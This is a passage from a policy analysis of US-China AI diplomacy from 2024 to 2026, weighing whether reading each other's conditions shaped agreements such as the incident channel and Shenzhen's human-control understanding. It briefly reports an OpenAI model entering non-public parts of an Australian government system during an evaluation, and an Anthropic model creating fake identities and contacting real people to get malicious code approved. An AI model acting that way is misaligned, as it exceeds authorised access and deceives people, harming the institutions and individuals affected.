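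Some of these answers will be harder to keep up than others. Indonesia and Singapore are among the countries whose chip imports need American licences under the November rule. The licensing requirement gives American officials a way to reward or delay a government without mentioning Pax Silica, though nothing suggests that Washington meant it as a punishment for joining WAICO.

A government that receives the letter could ask, in writing, which activities count as substantive engagement and what it would lose. If Washington answers precisely, the government can compare the two offers. If the answer is vague, Washington has probably not yet decided how far it would go, and the government would probably lose little by waiting. As of late October, no government was known to have lost its place in Pax Silica for joining WAICO. That is weak evidence that the condition is flexible, because Washington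 had only just stated it in public.

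## Whether the AI talks depended on reading conditions correctly

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at six meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. If cooperation depended on reading each other's conditions correctly, the successful meetings should be the ones where each side understood the other. But even perfect understanding doesn't guarantee an agreement, and governments can sign one despite misunderstanding each other.

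### What a correct reading can fix

Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of land. A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would do 10 units of damage to each side. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10), so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon gives three reasons why rational leaders might still fight.

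One is private information, where a state knows something its rival doesn't and has reason to hide or exaggerate it. If B has hidden forces, A may think it has a 90% chance of winning and demand at least 80 units. B knows the true odds and will give up no more than 70, so they fight. B could correct A's mistake by revealing its forces, but A could then prepare for them. Merely claiming to have them would be unconvincing, because B would claim the same if it had none. If A read B correctly, they would avoid this war.

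Leaders may also fail to reach a deal because neither can commit to keeping a promise. In the earlier example of testing models before release, each country gains 4 points a year if both test, but a country that secretly stops while the other continues gains 7 a year. Over a five-year agreement, honest testing is worth 20 points. Cheating is worth 14 if the other side takes two years to find out and then quits, but 21 if it takes three. When discovery takes three years, each government can predict that the other would cheat, so neither signs. Both already read the other correctly, so a better reading would not save the deal, though quicker detection would.

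Fearon's remaining reason for war is that some things can't be divided. He doubts that this explains many wars, because states can usually add a payment or take turns. In the AI talks, the problem has come up only in a small way, when governments disagreed over what to call the forum, and each government avoided it by using its own name for the forum.

This argument assumes that fighting harms both sides, which guarantees that some settlement would be better for both. A failed round of AI talks does much less harm, so there may be no deal to find. Suppose a freeze on development would be worth 20 points to Washington because it preserved the American lead, and would leave Beijing 30 points worse off for the same reason. Washington couldn't compensate Beijing without losing more than it gained from the freeze. If American negotiators read Beijing correctly, they would know to choose another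 subject, which would save time but produce no freeze.

A correct reading can even prevent an agreement. Suppose both governments are ready to endorse "human control" of AI, but Washington takes the phrase to cover the launch of major military operations, while Beijing takes it to cover models that might escape their developers. Each would reject the other's version, so they can both sign only if neither asks for a definition.

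### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Neither government is known to have set a condition for attending the Geneva talks in May 2024, but Beijing's demand for looser export controls came up during them. The delegations were mismatched, and Singer, who convenes unofficial meetings of American and Chinese AI experts, says the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI". The Americans afterwards called the discussion "candid and constructive", as Keaten and Chan reported, but it produced no agreement.

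This case best supports the view that misreading does damage, because a few questions about the agenda could have revealed the mismatch. But a correct reading would probably not have produced a deal on chips, because American officials would have refused the demand even if they had expected it. Had they expected it, they might have given chips a separate session and asked for Chinese engineers in the other one.

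Even then, the engineers would have needed a shared concern to work on. Singer thinks that in 2024 only the American side took the most extreme risks seriously. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab as a sign of change, because it has since built its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. The Geneva talks may therefore have failed because the two governments wanted different things. Singer's account of whose expectations were wrong is also an American one.

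Six months later Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons, although the United States had not met China's condition for resuming nuclear arms talks. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting.

American officials may have worked out that China's condition applied to the arms talks and not to every statement about nuclear weapons, or they may simply have tried and found Xi willing. Since both leaders already accepted the principle, they would probably have agreed on the statement even if American officials had understood the condition fairly poorly.

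### Beijing, May 2026

No condition is known to have preceded the next agreement either. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open government talks on AI, and the conditions came afterwards. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) takes its headline from a People's Daily commentary of 1 June that began warmly. The Yuyuan Tantian post followed three months later. Both came too late to be conditions for the agreement, though they could shape what the talks would cover.

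The two sides described the visit differently from the start. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit's results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. The event notice for *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), from CISS at Tsinghua University, said the leaders had agreed to "resume" government dialogue on AI, which makes Geneva the first round of the same series. Fortune (2026) described the subject as AI "development and governance", which is broader than safety and could easily include chips.

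A commentator quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* had already suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The two governments did roughly this in September.

Over the summer each side tried to work out what the other wanted. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because Trump had agreed to the talks two months before the partnerships were formed. More usefully, Chinese officials were still asking in July what would be on the agenda, partly so they could decide whom to send, Bloomberg reported. The delegations at Geneva had not matched, and asking was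 the obvious way to avoid repeating that mistake.

### The condition of 30 August

Yuyuan Tantian demanded proof of equal rules for American companies. Officials from both countries held an AI session in New York 21 days later, and on 26 September China announced an agreement to establish the dialogue. The condition might have been partly met or dropped, or it might never have applied to this kind of talk.

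There is little sign that Washington met it. No American document from those three weeks offered the proof, and the American accusations of distillation on 8 September were not conciliatory. The nearest thing to a concession came on 16 September, when Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems" and expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models. The leading American models are mostly closed and the Chinese ones mostly open, so an agenda that covered only open models would have been about China. By including closed models, Bessent put American companies' products up for discussion too.

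This addressed part of the complaint behind the condition, that Washington wanted to regulate everyone except itself. But agreeing to discuss American models doesn't prove that American rules work. Bessent also didn't mention the post, and he may have chosen the wording for other reasons.

The claim that Beijing dropped the condition has more support. The more authoritative commerce ministry offered talks ten days later without asking for proof, and the account did not repeat the demand in its September and October pieces. However, no Chinese ministry is known to have adopted the condition, so Beijing may never have held it.

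Most likely, the condition never applied to the New York session. It concerned "substantive" discussion, and the commerce ministry described the session as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, according to Global Times. The officials met on a day that also covered tariffs and investment. They set no limits on any model, so Beijing didn't have to count the session as substantive.

Beijing could use this explanation to excuse almost any meeting. It would be more convincing if China raised the condition again once the talks became more demanding. If American officials proposed joint tests of new models and the Chinese delegation first asked for proof about American companies, the condition had remained in place all along. If China agreed to the tests without asking for proof, it had probably dropped the condition or never meant it.

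It is also unclear whether anyone in Washington read the post as a condition. American officials may have judged correctly that it left room for talks, or they may never have seen it, and the talks would have gone ahead either way. They would probably also have gone ahead if officials had mistaken the post for a firm condition and offered an unnecessary concession. A misreading was likely to stop the talks only if it led Washington to cancel them.

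Beijing also had to decide whether to accept American terms. Washington wanted to discuss shared risks, and Greer said export controls were not on the AI agenda. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in People Matters' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. According to The Business Times, Bessent had recently warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. China still sent a delegation and accepted the narrow agenda, at least for the AI session. It could raise chips elsewhere in the trade talks, so the concession may have seemed small.

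### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

In New York, the Americans proposed what Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, calls a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Trump and Xi approved a channel a few days later. The channel is the most concrete result of any round, and both governments put it in writing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

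Neither text specifies what counts as an incident, who would answer at each end, or what the recipient should do next. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said either government should be able to warn the other promptly, but neither text requires either government to do so.

A real case shows why the missing definition matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

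| If the governments had to report | Would Washington have told Beijing? |
|---|---|
| Any AI intrusion into a government system | Yes |
| Only intrusions into each other's systems | No, because the system was Australian |
| Only intrusions that expose personal records | No, on OpenAI's account |

A broad definition would produce many alerts, and officials might start to ignore them if they received several a week. A narrow one could result in no alert being sent about an incident that later turned out to be serious. Governments also depend on their companies to report incidents. California's law usually gives companies 15 days to report to the state, so an American warning could come late or not at all unless the company told Washington sooner.

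Leaving "incident" undefined may have made the agreement easier by letting both governments avoid two arguments. If the Americans had insisted on counting a stolen model as an incident, the channel would have become a place to accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which Beijing had just threatened to answer with countermeasures. If the Chinese had insisted on including surveillance by American models, Anthropic would have been the likely target. There is no record of either demand.

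Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has mentioned possible protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Uncontrollable agents would be a good place to start on a definition, because both governments would want to know quickly that a runaway agent was not an attack, and neither would have to settle the argument over distillation first.

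### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the regional summit there, Trump had just rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi had called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Beijing had not made its objection to the new chip rule a condition for the meeting, and Washington kept the rule.

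When Bessent described the military understanding to CNBC the next day, he sometimes applied it to "any" military decisions and sometimes to "major" actions. The Straits Times also quoted him as saying that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". This last version is the weakest, because a commander could approve an operation at the start and let software choose every target afterwards.

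According to Global Times, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff (2026) printed a similar Xinhua version next to Bessent's.

| | Bessent's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Trump and Xi agreed | Xi said what the two countries should do |
| Subject | Military decisions | AI in general |
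| What humans must do | Take part in decisions, or in launching major operations | Keep AI under control |
| Where it appeared | A television interview | A published summary of the meeting |

The accounts are compatible, since a proposal to keep all AI under human control would presumably cover weapons too. But Bessent reported a specific agreement, while the Chinese account contains only a general proposal. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had already said much the same to two American visitors in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

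Bessent also had reason to interpret Xi's words as an agreement. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the trip he had listed keeping human judgement in control among his aims for the dialogue. The meeting was short and also covered trade, Taiwan, drugs and fraud, and interpreters presumably took up part of the hour. Most likely, the leaders did discuss human control and Bessent made the result sound more exact than it was. Xi may instead have agreed to the military version and preferred not to publish it, perhaps because his armed forces had not worked out what it would mean.

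Bessent's remark commits the US administration only politically, and only as long as Trump supports it. The Treasury doesn't command the armed forces, and a general could not follow the promise without knowing which version applied. China is committed to even less. Beijing could deny that there was any military agreement without contradicting anything it had published. It could also deploy a largely autonomous weapon and say that humans controlled it because they had given it its orders.

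The Lima statement was narrower, which makes it more valuable. It named one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published it, so either could quote it back to the other. The Shenzhen understanding could reach the same standard if the two governments put a one-sentence definition of a "major" operation in the record of a later meeting.

### The six rounds compared

| Round | Condition or demand | How the other side took it | Response | Met? | Agreed in writing |
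|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | China wanted export controls lifted | As outside the purpose of the talks | Washington refused to trade chips for safety | No | Nothing known |
| Lima, November 2024 | China wanted respect for its core interests before nuclear arms talks resumed | Apparently as a bar to those talks only | The leaders took up a narrower question | No | Human control over nuclear use, in both readouts |
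| Beijing, May 2026 | None known on AI | – | The leaders agreed to talk | – | A government dialogue on AI |
| New York, September 2026 | Yuyuan Tantian wanted proof of equal rules; Washington wanted to discuss shared risks | No public American reading; many in China suspected an attempt to hold it back | Both sides came | China's: no; Washington's: yes | One sentence in China's readout |
| Washington, September 2026 | No new one known | – | The leaders approved what officials had prepared | – | The dialogue and incident channel, in separate texts |
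| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China objected to the chip rule; Trump ruled out "globalist" regulation | As a disagreement that need not stop the meeting | Xi met Trump, and Washington kept the rule | No | Nothing on military AI |

No Chinese condition or objection in the table was met, yet five of the six rounds produced at least some progress. Washington therefore did not get these results by working out what Beijing needed and supplying it.

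But six rounds can't support much of a causal claim. The pattern most favourable to the idea that reading matters would be for Geneva to be the only round anyone misread and the only one that failed. Even then, if misreading had no effect, the failure would have fallen on the misread round by chance one time in six. The rounds also depended on each other, since the New York talks prepared the summit in Washington a few days later.

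Hindsight weakens the comparison further, because people look for misunderstandings mainly when talks fail. Washington may have completely misread the August post, but nobody had much reason to ask because the talks went ahead. Internal memos would be better evidence than a few more rounds of talks. Historians know how Khrushchev came to expect a deal on three inspections because they have letters and later accounts from several of the people involved. Nothing comparable is available for the AI talks.

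### Other explanations for the results

Several things changed between Geneva and the talks of 2026, and any of them could explain the better results.

Anthropic's Mythos model gave both governments a new reason to talk. Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned banks to prepare for attacks. According to Bloomberg, Chinese officials feared Mythos but also asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. Concern about Mythos fits the timing of the talks in May well but fits their content less well, because neither government's published text deals with access to such models or limits on using them.

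The summer's incidents better explain the content of the talks. OpenAI's model entered the Australian portal in June, and in August news came out that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. A channel for AI incidents is a natural response to such events. But the incidents can't explain the decision to open a dialogue, because Trump and Xi had already made it in May.

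Trade bargaining is the explanation with the most direct evidence. China's commerce ministry said that trade teams had negotiated the AI consensus between 20 and 23 September, along with other results for the leaders' meeting, according to Global Times. Mint reports that the summit also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and that the two sides added two months to a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) says Beijing was already trying in May to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. On this view, China agreed to discuss AI partly to keep the wider relationship calm, and would have done so however Washington interpreted its conditions.

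The leaders' wish for results may explain the timing even better. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met at Woodside in 2023, and every written agreement since has also coincided with a leaders' meeting. When officials met without their leaders in Geneva and New York, each side published only its own summary. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was an exception because it produced no written result on AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times there that both sides might want to start with something "relatively easy". He meant farm trade, but an incident channel was also relatively easy to agree on when it was left undefined.

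These explanations can all be partly true. Mythos and the incidents probably explain why AI was on the agenda, while trade and the leaders' calendar explain when the governments agreed and why they promised so little. Reading conditions correctly explains less of what they signed, but it may have mattered more in keeping the talks going, because either government could have treated the August post or the November chip rule as a reason to stay away. Chinese officials' questions about the agenda in July may also have helped avoid a mismatch between delegations like the one in Geneva, though the record doesn't show how well the delegations matched in New York.

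The next few months could help distinguish between the explanations. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the AI dialogue continues, trade bargaining was less important than it now looks. If officials agree on a definition of an incident at a session with no leaders present, the wish for summit results can't be the full explanation. And if Beijing asks again for proof about American companies, Washington's answer will be the first good test of whether a government's reading of such a condition matters.
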